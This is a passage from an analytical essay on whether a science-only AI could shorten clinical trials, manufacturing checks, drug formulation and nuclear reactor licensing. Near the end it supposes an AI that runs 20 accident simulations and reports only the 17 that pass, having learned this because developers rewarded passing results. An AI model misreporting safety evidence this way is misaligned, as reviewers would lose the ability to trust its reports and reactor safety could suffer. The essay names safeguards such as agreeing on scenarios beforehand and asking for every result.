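| Sign contracts with hospitals | The negotiators | The terms | Human-facing |
| Find suitable patients in records | Analysis | Access to the records | Technical |
| Obtain consent | The patient | Agreement | Human-facing |
| Enrol the full number | New cases, hospitals and patients | Willingness to take part | Mixed |
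| Follow the patients | The disease and the drug | Continued consent | Physical wait |
| Clean the data | Analysis, then replies from hospitals | Corrections | Mixed |
| Calculate the final result | Analysis | The plan agreed beforehand | Technical |

Consent requires talking to patients, but these conversations happen during enrolment, so shortening them would rarely make a trial end sooner. The number of patients who agree matters more. Hospital contracts can delay every step that follows them, as they did in the Florida office that Martinez and colleagues timed. Calculating the final result is already quick once the data are ready. Cleaning the data takes longer, because someone has to ask a hospital whether a patient really weighed 7 kilograms or a nurse left off a zero. The Global Health Network's *Run Clinical Program Phase 2* advises companies to start cleaning data as they arrive,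 which prevents much of this work from delaying the result, even without AI.

### Could a trial take one year?

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, thinks better drugs will lead to faster trials. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* quotes him speculating to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that drugs with larger effects need smaller trials and can qualify for accelerated approval. He also expects AI analysis to replace some slow experiments, through better dose selection, new surrogate endpoints and comparison groups built from existing data. But he told Patel that a large number of new drugs would leave the approval pipeline "jammed up" unless regulators changed rules written for "drugs that barely work".

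Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials faster and more plentiful, replies that he has confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10 per cent of drugs that enter human trials are eventually approved. AI might raise that share, but a company that feels sure of its drug still has to recruit patients, ship vials, satisfy regulators and wait for the disease to run its course. She also doubts that AI will soon predict reliably which drugs will work. Most systems learn from data on cells and animals, and the human data that would improve them come from the same slow trials.

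Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Rats without ovaries lose bone in much the same way, so companies can pick good candidate drugs before they test them in people. Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 57.8 per cent across all diseases. Yet they typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because fractures are rare and it takes many people and several years to record enough of them. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development. The cost of trials may not fully explain this, since doctors already have several osteoporosis drugs and most patients who break a bone never receive one.

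The example shows that a high chance of success doesn't make a trial short, but it is weaker evidence about Amodei's other claim, which concerns the size of the effect. In the sample-size formula, n is proportional to 1/δ², so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many patients. At the same recruitment rate, enrolment would take about four months instead of 16.3. If each patient then needed six months of follow-up, the trial would take ten months from the first enrolment to the last visit, and Amodei's year would look reasonable. With 52 weeks of follow-up, as in the rentosertib trial, it would take sixteen months however good the AI was at designing drugs. The recruitment rate might also fall, because a company that needs fewer patients may save money by running the trial at fewer hospitals.

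A stronger drug can sometimes shorten the follow-up as well. When a trial counts events such as fractures, the number it needs is roughly

4(z₁ + z₂)²/(ln h)²

where h is the rate of events on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. Imagine a trial of 10,000 women, half of them on a placebo, in which 25 of the placebo group break a hip each year. A drug that prevents 80 per cent of those fractures has an h of 0.2 and needs about 13 fractures in all. With 30 a year across both groups, they would occur in a little over five months.

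That calculation is optimistic, because new bone takes time to grow and the drug would probably show little benefit in the first months. The choice of comparison matters even more. If the other group received an existing drug that prevents half of all hip fractures, h would be 0.4 and the trial would need about 38 fractures. Only 17 or 18 would occur each year, so the trial would take more than two years. Each partly effective treatment therefore makes it harder to prove that the next one works. Mary Bouxsein of Harvard Medical School made this point in 2008, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank.

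The need to check safety also limits how small and short a trial can be. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a company has to treat about 3,000 people. A trial of 80 patients could prove that a very strong drug works but reveal almost nothing about such a rare harm. If the harm appears only after two years of use, a one-year trial will miss it however many patients it includes. Regulators accept more uncertainty when patients would otherwise die soon, which is one reason cancer drugs move through trials faster than drugs that healthy people might take for decades.

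So Amodei's estimate of a year is plausible for a strong drug that shows its benefit within months and is tested in a disease with no good treatment. For most diseases that progress slowly, trials would probably take longer unless regulators accept an earlier measurement in place of the final outcome.

### Twelve years to change an endpoint

Bone density is such a measurement. Doctors have used it since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial records it, so nobody had to invent a test or run a new trial to find out whether it predicts fractures. In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics started a project called SABRE to get the FDA to accept it, which the FDA did on 19 December 2025. The IFP account of those twelve years is Teslo's own case study, so it supports her argument but isn't independent of it.

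By 2018 the team had gathered and analysed records of more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials. Because companies had merged or sold their drugs, the team had to trace who owned each set of data and then negotiate for it. Its leaders said this, not the statistics, was the slow part. They did the work alongside their ordinary jobs, with about $2 million for the whole effort. A science-only AI could have put the files into a common format and run the analysis, but it could not have persuaded the lawyers to release them.

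The FDA's qualification process took the remaining seven years. SABRE, a project backed by the bone research society ASBMR, sent its first letter in 2018 and announced in November 2023 that it had submitted its full plan (ASBMR, 2023). In March 2024 the FDA promised a ruling within ten months but took 21 (ASBMR, 2024). Meanwhile, a small company called Entera Bio negotiated permission to use bone density in its own Phase III trial, five months before the general ruling.

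The caution came from a trial in the 1990s, which found that fluoride made bones denser without preventing fractures, because it changed the mineral itself and left the bone more brittle. SABRE had to show that drugs that work in other ways would not have the same problem. It compared trials to estimate how much of the variation in fracture reduction the change in density could explain. For both spine fractures and fractures elsewhere in the body, at least one density measure explained more than 65 per cent, a level that researchers often call strong. The share was lower for hip fractures, which are rarer. An AI that understood bone chemistry might well have spotted the problem with fluoride early, and evidence of this kind could make regulators more willing to trust a surrogate.

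The saving in time is smaller than the saving in patients. FDA (2025) accepted the change in hip density after 24 months as the measure, so follow-up alone takes two years. IFP estimates that a trial could now manage with 500 to 1,000 patients, but its estimate of under 18 months to finish is too short for that measure. The agency estimates that fracture trials take two to five years. A company might therefore save up to three years, or almost nothing if its fracture trial would have been short, but either way it would have thousands fewer women to recruit.

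Teslo concludes that institutions have to change, and Amodei largely agrees. Amodei asks agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI-based methods. Teslo favours Australia's system for early trials, in which an ethics committee reviews the science and the company only notifies the regulator. She writes that Australian hospitals can start dosing about twice as fast as American ones, although that figure comes from informal interviews.

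### Success without speed

Some early evidence suggests that AI is raising success rates. IQVIA compared drugs that small companies had developed with AI to drugs that similar companies had developed without it. According to Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, 75 per cent of the AI group succeeded in Phase I over the latest three years, a substantial advantage. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few of the AI drugs had finished Phase III to compare.

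The AI group was small, because IQVIA counted only programmes where it could verify that AI had played a part. Success rates across the industry did not change, and Roland found no effect on overall speed. Phase I mostly tests safety, so the result fits the idea that AI is designing cleaner molecules, but it doesn't show that AI is better at picking drugs that work. Most of these companies used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew, and such drugs may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

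A higher success rate could get patients a treatment sooner, even if every trial takes as long as before. Suppose companies test drugs for a disease one at a time, and each failure takes four years while the eventual success takes ten. If one drug in ten succeeds, there are on average nine failures first, and patients wait 46 years. If one in two succeeds, there is on average one failure first, and they wait 14. The 32 years saved come entirely from having fewer failures, since the successful drug still spends ten years in trials. The real saving would be smaller because companies usually test several drugs at once.

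## Checking whether a design can be manufactured

A successful trial shows that a drug works, but the company still has to make millions of doses that match the ones in the trial. A carmaker faces a similar problem with a part that performs well in a crash simulation. In manufacturability analysis, engineers check whether a factory could make a design repeatedly, within tolerance (the permitted error in each dimension or property) and at acceptable cost. They try to do this before anyone builds the production line, because changing a drawing is much cheaper than changing a factory.

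Whether a part can be made sometimes depends only on its design and sometimes also on who will make it. No cutter can hollow out a sealed cavity inside a solid block, but a deep, narrow hole may be possible in one workshop and impossible in another that has shorter drills. *BenDFM* (Ballegeer and Benoit, 2026) also separates whether a factory can make a part at all from how much effort it would take. A science-only AI could judge the sealed cavity from the drawing alone, but it would need a list of the workshop's tools to judge the hole.

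It would also need examples of failure, which companies rarely keep. Ballegeer and Benoit therefore simulated 20,000 bent sheet-metal parts, including many that would collide with the bending tools. The AI models they trained on these parts did worse on questions that depended on the tools than on questions about shape.

### Shape rules and redesign

Suppose a workshop has to cut a rectangular pocket in a metal block. A rotating cutter leaves rounded corners, so the pocket can't have sharp ones. A cutter thin enough for a tight corner may be too short to reach the bottom, and a thin wall beside the pocket may bend during cutting.

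In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks-Based Tolerance-Aware Manufacturability Assessment Integrating Design-for-Manufacturing Principles*, Deylami, Izadipour and Alaeddini (2026) wrote rules like these into a script, used it to label invented designs as makeable or unmakeable, and trained a neural network on the labels. For blocks with both a hole and a pocket, the network correctly identified 86 per cent of the unmakeable designs and 93 per cent of the makeable ones. It would rank a random makeable design above a random unmakeable one about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the best of fourteen other methods.

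The original script would score 100 per cent on the same test, because it generated the correct answers. A network like this would be more useful where nobody has written down the rules, but those cases have few labelled examples.

Deylami and colleagues then used the network to repair a bad design, changing whichever measurement it blamed most.

| Change | Predicted chance that the part is makeable |
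|---|---|
| Original design, with sharp corners | 0.4% |
| Round the pocket's corners to a 2.5 mm radius | 2.2% |
| Increase the radius to 5 mm, so a thicker cutter can reach the bottom | 13.2% |
| Move the pocket, thickening the thinnest wall from 1 mm to 7 mm | 13.0% |
| Shorten the hole from 30 mm to 20 mm | 76.9% |

They machined the final version successfully, but the version with the 1 mm wall came out badly distorted. Fixing that wall was essential, yet the score fell slightly because the hole still broke a rule. A designer who kept only the changes that raised the score would have restored the thin wall.

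Ordinary 3D printing software already warns about steep overhangs, which may sag because nothing supports them. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) used language models to choose and apply a correction, such as turning the part or adding a sloped edge. The test case was a birdhouse, so it is too early to say how well this works on industrial parts.

### Tolerances that add up

The parts of a machine can each be acceptable on their own and still not fit together. Suppose three plates have to slide into a slot in a housing. The plates are 10, 20 and 30 millimetres thick, with tolerances of ±0.1, ±0.2 and ±0.2 millimetres. The slot is 60.6 ± 0.4 millimetres wide, which leaves a planned gap of 0.6 millimetres.

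In the worst case all four errors add up to 0.9 millimetres, and the plates don't fit. But four extreme errors in the same direction are unlikely. If the errors are independent, engineers can use the root-sum-square formula:

T = √(t₁² + t₂² + t₃² + t₄²)

Each t is one part's tolerance, and T is the tolerance of the gap. T is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16), or 0.5 millimetres, so the gap should nearly always be between 0.1 and 1.1 millimetres. If each tolerance equals three standard deviations of a bell curve, about one assembly in 6,000 won't fit.

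The formula also shows which tolerances are worth tightening. Halving the slot's tolerance cuts T from 0.5 to 0.36, while halving the thinnest plate's tolerance cuts it only to 0.49.

A spreadsheet can do this arithmetic instantly, so AI would save little time on it. Knowing how a factory's errors behave is harder. If a worn tool makes every slot 0.2 millimetres too narrow, which is still within tolerance, about one assembly in 120 won't fit. Someone has to measure the factory's parts to find such an error.

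### Simulating the cutting and moulding

After the drawing passes these checks, someone has to write the program that guides the cutting machine. *MillBill* (2026) describes an AI system for this job. Geometric software chooses which sides to cut from, plots the cutter's path and simulates the result, while a language model adjusts the tools and cutting speeds. Across 100 parts, an average of 97.4 per cent of the simulated surface was within 0.1 millimetres of the design. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had to write its own geometry code, averaged 94.3 per cent.

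Part of that lead came from extra attempts. MillBill could correct its program twice after seeing the simulation, while GPT-6 Astra got no such feedback. With one attempt, MillBill reached 95.6 per cent.

MillBill reached 97.0 per cent with the language model switched off. The remaining parts were geometry, tables of workshop practice and a small network that recognizes holes and pockets, none of which models people. This is unusually direct evidence that a science-only AI could do the work, even under the strict reading of the restriction.

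It doesn't show that 97 per cent of the parts would be usable, since one bad surface can make a part scrap. The simulation also leaves out how the workshop clamps the part and how the cutter bends and wears.

Honda has tested a faster way to predict how short glass fibres line up in some of its plastic parts. The fibres line up as molten plastic flows into the mould, making the part stronger in some directions than others. Crash engineers need to know those directions, and a moulding specialist used to spend about 25 hours per part working them out. Ito, Nakagawa and Tatsukawa (2026), in *From AI Surrogate to Engineering Tool*, report that an AI model trained on 4,000 flow simulations cut this to about six minutes in Honda's own design work. Of the 25 hours, 20 went on dividing the part into small elements for the simulator and only 2.5 on the simulation itself, so speeding up the simulator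 alone would have saved at most a tenth of the time.

The actual saving is often less than 25 hours, because engineers often skipped the analysis and treated the plastic as equally strong in every direction. Those engineers gain accuracy instead. In a test on one bracket, the older shortcut underestimated the peak force by 19 per cent, while an analysis using the AI's fibre directions overestimated it by 11.4 per cent and placed the cracks correctly.

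The AI's first attempt at the bracket was 21 per cent off, less accurate than the shortcut. The bracket is ring-shaped, and only 2 of the 20 training shapes were rings, so the team trained a separate model for rings. Honda approved the tool for design use in March 2025, and its crash-safety group has begun using it in a limited way.

The tool also needs data on where the plastic enters the mould. Suppliers keep their moulding conditions secret, and Honda often hasn't chosen a supplier when the crash analysis has to run. Ito and colleagues used a survey of 46 production parts to write a procedure for estimating the entry points. It predicts the right number of entry points 90 per cent of the time. This is a prediction of a mould designer's choice, but physics largely determines that choice, and the procedure wouldn't help anyone manipulate the designer.

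Plastic parts can also warp as they cool. *Uncertainty Analysis of Experimental Parameters for Reducing Warpage in Injection Molding* (2026) simulates a small box under different mould temperatures, injection speeds, packing pressures and packing times. Finding a problem in simulation is valuable because a real trial needs a finished mould. Suppose 30 per cent of moulds need a correction that takes four weeks. If simulation halves that share, it saves an average of 0.6 weeks per mould, which is probably more time than the analysis used to take.

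### A medicine that dissolves and keeps

For a tablet, chemists have to choose the drug's solid form. Many molecules can pack into several kinds of crystal, and the most stable kind usually dissolves least. The rate at which particles dissolve is roughly

dM/dt = D × A × (C_s − C)/h

where M is the dissolved mass, D measures how fast the molecule spreads through water, A is the particles' surface area, C_s is the drug's solubility, C is the concentration already in the water, and h is the thickness of the still layer around each particle. Grinding particles to a tenth of their diameter gives ten times the surface area, so they dissolve at least ten times as fast at first.

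But grinding barely changes the drug's solubility. If a patient takes 500 milligrams with 250 millilitres of water and 0.5 milligrams dissolve per millilitre, only 125 milligrams can dissolve at once. The chemists may then need a salt of the drug or a glassy, non-crystalline form, which dissolves better but may crystallize on the shelf. An AI can rank the likely forms by energy, but chemists still have to test in the laboratory which ones appear and how long they last.

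Antibodies usually come as injections, and the main worry is that they will clump or make the liquid too thick for a needle. Greasy patches on their surfaces tend to stick together, while electric charges of the same sign push molecules apart. A common score, the Developability Index, combines these effects:

DI = S − βQ²

Here S measures the greasy patches, Q is the total charge and β is a constant. A lower score means less risk. But Q is zero both for a molecule with no charges and for one with ten positive charges on one side and ten negative charges on the other, even though the second molecule's two sides could attract its neighbours. *Multi-Assay Antibody Developability Prediction with Shared Structure-Language Representations* (2026) makes the general point that such summary scores lose detail about where features are on the surface.

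Machine learning could recover some of that detail if it had enough measurements. *Guided Generation for Developable Antibodies* (2025) uses a dataset covering nine properties of 246 antibodies that had reached human trials, up from 137 in a widely used 2017 dataset. That is still far fewer than the 300,000 designs that Deylami and colleagues generated.

One way around the shortage is to train on calculated scores. *Multi-Objective Amortized CDRH3 Sequence Sampling Diversifies Promising Antibody Candidates* (2026) uses 2,409 antibodies and labels the 20 per cent with the lowest Developability Index as suitable. A model trained on those labels learns to imitate the index, including its mistakes. High accuracy alone would also mean little, since a model that rejected every antibody would be right 80 per cent of the time. None of this work measures how many weeks a company would save, so any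 figure for antibodies would be a guess.

### Fewer experiments, but not always fewer weeks

Chemists also have to choose the conditions for making the drug, such as temperature, acidity, concentration and stirring speed. Trying three values of each in every combination takes 3⁴, or 81, experiments. An AI can run a few, fit a model that predicts the yield and how uncertain each prediction is, and then pick the next experiment that seems most likely to give a large improvement. If it finds good conditions after 20 experiments, that is 61 fewer than trying every combination.

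If each experiment takes three days and the laboratory has nine reactors, running all 81 experiments takes nine rounds, or 27 days. Running 20 experiments one at a time takes 60 days, because each choice depends on the previous result. If the AI picks nine at a time and needs three rounds, the work takes nine days. The best method therefore depends on whether reactors, time or the drug is scarcest.

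### Forecasting shelf life

Most drugs break down faster when they are warm, so a short test in a hot cabinet can stand in for a longer one at room temperature. The Arrhenius equation gives the rate:

k = A × e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate of breakdown, A is a constant for the reaction, E is the energy needed to start it, R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. Suppose a drug loses 3 per cent of its strength in six months at 40°C and may lose no more than 5 per cent before it expires. If E is 83 kilojoules per mole, breakdown is about five times slower at 25°C, and the drug lasts about 50 months. If E is 60 kilojoules per mole, breakdown is only 3.2 times slower, and the drug lasts about 32 months.

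Chemists can estimate E by testing at several temperatures, and an AI could choose those tests and add the effect of humidity. The forecast is less reliable for antibodies because heat can make them unfold and clump in ways that never happen in a refrigerator, while a slower process that matters there may not show up in the hot test.

Regulators therefore also want results from real storage, typically a year's worth for a conventional drug, before a company applies for approval. This test adds no delay if it runs alongside a longer Phase III trial. But a company that changes the tablet late may have to start the test again, so a good early forecast can save up to a year by helping the company avoid a form that degrades too quickly in storage.

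### When drug supply sets the date

The IQ Consortium, an association of drug companies, surveyed its members on how long it takes to go from finding a drug's dose-limiting toxicity in animals to giving the first person a dose. *A pharmaceutical industry survey results on the cycle time, drivers and enablers* (Campbell, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports medians of 15 months for ordinary tablets and capsules, 17.4 for intravenous small-molecule drugs, and 15 for intravenous antibodies and other intravenous large molecules. For every type, the longest step was making the active ingredient to clinical standards and releasing it for use, which took 6 to 12 months.

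In the earlier example of skipping six months of toxicity studies, making the drug took only five months. If making the ingredient takes nine months instead, skipping the studies saves no time.

Companies that started making the ingredient before the toxicity report was ready tended to reach the first dose sooner. This suggests that drug supply often determines when the first dose can be given, though companies that take this risk may also hurry in other ways. Better toxicity prediction could reduce the money lost by starting early. If a batch costs $2 million and the drug has a 30 per cent chance of failing on toxicity, starting early wastes an average of $600,000. If screening cuts that chance to 10 per cent, the average waste falls to $200,000, and more companies might start early.

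Toxicity studies can be the limiting step instead, especially when they have to wait for material. Lonza's *early decisions in drug development* calls these studies "often a bottleneck" and says the company can supply material for them in as little as two and a half months. Lonza makes drugs for other companies, so that figure is its advertised best case.

Of the 6 to 12 months, a science-only AI could shorten the time it takes to choose a process, but not the time it takes to run the reactions, test the batch and get the quality department's approval. If choosing the process takes two months and the AI does it in two weeks, the ingredient is ready about six weeks sooner.

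### Sorting the steps

Before selling a drug, a company usually makes several full-size validation batches to show that its process gives the same result each time. Analysis can make these batches more likely to succeed, but the factory still has to make them. An AI can also calculate that a part needs 40 minutes of cutting, but the price a workshop quotes depends partly on how much it wants the job.

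| Task | What the clock waits for | What people supply or decide | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a part against shape rules | Analysis | The drawing and list of tools | Technical |
| Add up tolerances | Analysis | Measurements from the factory | Technical |
| Simulate cutting or moulding | Analysis | Material and machine data | Technical |
| Predict whether an antibody will clump | Analysis | Laboratory measurements | Technical |
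| Choose the next process experiment | Analysis | The required yield and purity | Technical |
| Run the experiment | The reaction | Nothing | Physical wait |
| Forecast shelf life | Analysis | Results of short, hot tests | Technical |
| Set the expiry date | Analysis, then the regulator | Whether to accept the forecast | Mixed |
| Store samples in real time | The drug | Nothing | Physical wait |
| Build a mould | The toolmaker's machines | The order | Physical wait |
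| Make validation batches | The factory | The order | Physical wait |
| Get a quotation | The supplier | The price | Human-facing |
| Sign a supply contract | The negotiators | The terms | Human-facing |
| Inspect the factory | The inspectors | Whether its practices are acceptable | Human-facing |

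## Producing safety evidence for a regulator

A company that can make a product reliably often still needs a regulator's permission to sell or operate it. The company and the regulator first settle what the company has to show. Engineers then generate the evidence, someone writes it up, and the regulator judges it. A science-only AI would be most useful for generating the evidence, but the AI tools the nuclear industry has publicized most are those that help with the writing.

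### How a reactor gets its permit

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors in the United States. Each of the three recent projects described below needs a permit to build and later a separate licence to operate.

Written rules don't settle everything an applicant has to show. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned power company, is planning a reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee. In December 2024 it met the NRC to ask about the pool that holds spent fuel, according to the NRC's *Clinch River Nuclear Site Application*. During refuelling, a gate opens and connects the pool to the water above the reactor. TVA asked whether the guidance for fuel pools applies to all of the connected water while the gate is open. A science-only AI could calculate how the water would behave, but TVA would still have to ask the NRC what its guidance is meant to cover.

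Most of the evidence comes from calculation, backed by tests of fuel and materials. For accident analysis, engineers simulate events such as a broken pipe or a power cut and check that the fuel stays below its temperature limit. A reactor produces heat even after it shuts down, because the products of fission keep decaying. If nothing removes that heat, the coolant warms at a rate of

dT/dt = P/(m × c)

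where P is the heat produced, m is the coolant's mass and c is its heat capacity. TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is building a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer in Wyoming that will produce 840 megawatts of heat at full power, according to Power Magazine's *A Historic First*. About an hour after shutdown, it would still produce roughly 10 megawatts. If it held 1,000 tonnes of sodium (an invented figure), the temperature would rise by about 29°C an hour. With a limit 200°C away, operators would have about seven hours to restore cooling.

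Probabilistic risk assessment adds an estimate of how likely each accident is. Kemmerer's application was the first for a US power reactor to base its whole safety case on this kind of reasoning.

The company puts its results in a safety analysis report. NRC staff check that the application is complete enough to review, question the applicant, and write their own safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the commissioners, reviewed the Kemmerer application independently, according to World Nuclear News' *Final safety evaluation completed for Wyoming advanced reactor*. The commissioners decide on the application after a hearing.

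### A fault tree with people in it

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years. Two backup pumps then start, and either one is enough. Each fails to start 1 per cent of the time, so if the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. But the same technician maintains both pumps, and there is a 0.0005 chance that one repeated mistake has disabled them both. If the pumps fail, operators can still open a valve by hand, and they fail to do so 10 per cent of the time. The expected number of accidents per year is

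0.1 × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.0005) × 0.1 = 0.000006

or about one in 170,000 years. If the limit for this accident is one in 100,000 years, the design passes.

The tree also shows which changes would help. A third pump would cut the risk by only about a sixth, because the technician could disable that one too. Giving each of the two pumps its own technician could cut it by as much as five sixths.

Two of the four numbers in this calculation describe people. Specialists often estimate such numbers with a table of conditions that make errors more likely. SPAR-H, a method developed for the NRC, starts with a 1 per cent chance that operators misdiagnose a problem. High stress doubles that figure, and a poor control layout multiplies it by ten. Together they raise the chance to 20 per cent, so the example reactor would have an accident about once in 83,000 years and fail the limit. These multipliers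 predict what people will do, so they amount to a crude human model inside a technical document.

A science-only AI could do the rest of the assessment without seeing the multipliers. It would describe the situation to specialists, including which alarms sound and how many minutes remain, and they would give it the probability that operators fail. As in the electric-car example, it could also work out the break-even point. The design passes as long as operators fail less than one time in six.

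Many operator actions may not need an estimate. The AI can first assume that operators fail every time, and ask for an estimate only where the plant would then fail to meet its limit. In the example, if using separate technicians removed the shared mistake, the plant would be right at its limit even if nobody ever opened the valve. Designs that rely less on operators need fewer of these estimates. The BWRX-300, the reactor TVA has chosen, has passive safety systems and circulates its cooling water without pumps.

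Fixed error rates work less well when one error leads to another. If two rescue actions each fail 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. But operators who have misread a gauge may get both wrong. If the second action fails 50 per cent of the time when the first has failed, both fail 5 per cent of the time. Specialists also have to specify how one failure affects the chance of another.

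People also cause accidents that nobody thought to put in the tree. In 1975 a worker at TVA's Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of several safety systems. A science-only AI could search combinations of broken parts far more thoroughly than engineers can, but people would have to suggest human actions such as checking for leaks with a candle.

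### How long the reviews took

The NRC has approved construction of these three commercial projects since March 2026.

| Project | Work with the NRC before applying | Formal review | Length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer, Wyoming | Several years | May 2024 to March 2026 | 22 months |
| Clinch River, Tennessee | February 2022 to April 2025 | July 2025 to September 2026 | 14 months |
| Long Mott, Texas | From 2018 | Ended November 2026 | 18 months |

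NRC (2026) gives the Kemmerer dates and reports that staff finished the technical part in less than 18 months. The agency first aimed to complete the review by August 2026. It later moved the target to the end of 2025 and missed it by about three months, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the Clinch River review finished four months early. In both cases, about three months passed between the staff's safety evaluation and the decision, so faster analysis could not have shortened that wait.

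AI does not seem to explain the faster review at Clinch River, where the NRC cut its estimate of the staff time needed from 25,000 hours to 16,500. In *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status* (Vivanco, 2026), a letter to TVA, the NRC's lead project manager credits efficient reviewing and frequent discussions with the company. TVA also had a head start, because the site already had a permit certifying its suitability and the reactor draws on licensing work done for an older design.

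The early work took much longer than the formal review. TVA spent more than three years on it, and Long Mott's began in 2018, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. Some of that time was spent designing the reactors, so not all of it counts as a later stage. X-energy still has to finalize its design for the Long Mott reactors, even though the project now has a construction permit.

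President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, tells the NRC to set binding deadlines of 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and one year for a final decision on continuing to run an existing one. Limits on the hourly fees the NRC can charge are meant to enforce these deadlines.

The schedule now in force is looser than the order. NRC gives its staff 18 months from the day they accept an application to issue a final safety evaluation. It has introduced the fee caps but has left binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rule. If the order's 18 months ran from filing, Kemmerer would have missed the deadline, since its decision took two years, and Clinch River would have met it, at about 17 months from the first part of its application. A deadline that starts at filing could also give both sides a reason to deal with difficult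 questions before then, which would shorten the official review time without getting the permit issued any sooner.

By May 2026 the NRC had finished five of its 27 planned rules and proposed seven others, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear EOs* (2026). In July it proposed a 553-page package of 17 measures, which it hopes to finalize around the end of the year, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

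A faster permit doesn't always get a reactor built sooner. TVA has no construction date and is still negotiating who will share the cost. Dow, the chemical company that owns the Long Mott site, expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. TerraPower expects construction at Kemmerer to last until February 2031. Permission to start some work early can also keep part of the review from delaying construction. For example, the NRC let TVA excavate at Clinch River before it had the permit.

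### What AI has written so far

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool called Gordian had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day. The department says this usually takes a team four to six weeks. Everstar, which makes Gordian, worked on the project with Microsoft and two national laboratories.

The tool converted a safety analysis written for the department's own approval process into a chapter of an NRC application. Experts had written the source documents and the instructions for each step, so the one day doesn't include the time spent generating the evidence or preparing the tool. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert who reviewed the chapter judged it to be about what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first version that still needed work.

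Gordian usefully found information missing from its sources, but it had some trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a coolant normally runs at 480 to 520°C and must never exceed 650°C. If the document gives 650°C as the top of the normal range, operators following it could run the coolant at its safety limit, with no margin left. A program that compared every labelled temperature with the design data could catch this error without knowing anything about people.

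The time saved by having an AI draft chapters depends on how a company organizes its writing. Suppose each of ten chapters takes five weeks to write, or two weeks if experts only have to correct an AI's draft. The company files 30 weeks sooner if one team writes the chapters one after another, but only three weeks sooner if separate teams write them at the same time. Faster writing doesn't bring the filing forward if the company is still waiting for the results of a fuel test.

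The larger claims come from people who develop or use the tools. The Department of Energy says AI could cut drafting and review times by as much as 50 per cent, but that is a projection by its own National Reactor Innovation Center. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) quotes Gates as saying that TerraPower uses AI to check plans and designs and to handle paperwork such as NRC permits, but he gave no figure for the time saved. Jackson Harter of Idaho National Laboratory told the same newspaper that AI can get an expert "between 70 and 90%" of the way. The remaining work could still take most of the time if it contains the difficult judgements.

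Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that using generative AI for licensing oversimplifies the work and creates risks. Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the government to ban it from nuclear permitting. The institute's *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* points to language models' factual errors and tendency to overgeneralize scientific findings, and warns that even tiny errors could make a reactor unsafe. That is a good reason not to rely on AI-written text without redoing its calculations, but a weaker reason to ban a tool that only searches for gaps, since a false alarm takes an hour of an engineer's time and any gap the tool misses was already there.

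AI could also help generate the evidence. Researchers at the University of Wyoming and Idaho National Laboratory are using a language model to move data between established simulations of nuclear fuel and catch common errors. As with Honda's plastic parts, preparing simulations can take longer than running them, so this could save a lot of time. The researchers have not yet reported how much.

None of this directly tests a science-only AI, because these tools use general language models, which meet the restriction only if it applies just to how a model is used. A science-only AI could instead deliver its inputs, code and results in a fixed format, and people or a separate writing program like Drexler's interface could turn them into prose.

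### Informing a reviewer or persuading one

An applicant seeking approval for a reactor informs the reviewer by supplying facts that would be different if the reactor were unsafe, such as fuel temperatures. A reassuring tone can persuade the reviewer but doesn't inform them, because the applicant could use the same tone for an unsafe reactor.

A safety report can mislead even if every number in it is correct. For example, an AI could simulate an accident under 20 sets of assumptions, find that the fuel overheats in three of them, and report only the other 17. It could learn to do this without a model of humans if developers rewarded it only for passing results. Reviewers can guard against this by agreeing on the 20 sets beforehand and asking for every result.

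An AI can answer many of a reviewer's questions without modelling the reviewer. For example, the answer to "How hot does the fuel get if this valve sticks half open?" is the same whoever asks. "Is the margin adequate?" is harder because the answer depends on what worries the reviewer. An AI that understood people might guess what the worry is. A science-only AI could calculate the margin against every limit in the rules, or an engineer could phone the reviewer and then give the AI a more precise question.

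Explanations are harder still, because a good one depends on what the reader already knows. The AI could offer several levels of detail, from a one-line result to the full equations, and let the reviewer choose. It would probably explain less well than a system that knew its reader, but reviewers might accept that in return for evidence that wasn't tailored to them.

A system that remembered which answers satisfied which reviewers would gradually build a model of those reviewers. Resetting it after each task, as Drexler proposed, would prevent this, but the applicant's staff would still remember which answers worked. Before TVA applied, the NRC examined a draft of its application and told TVA what it found. Such a review helps applicants fix real gaps, but it also shows them what reviewers look for, whether or not they use AI.

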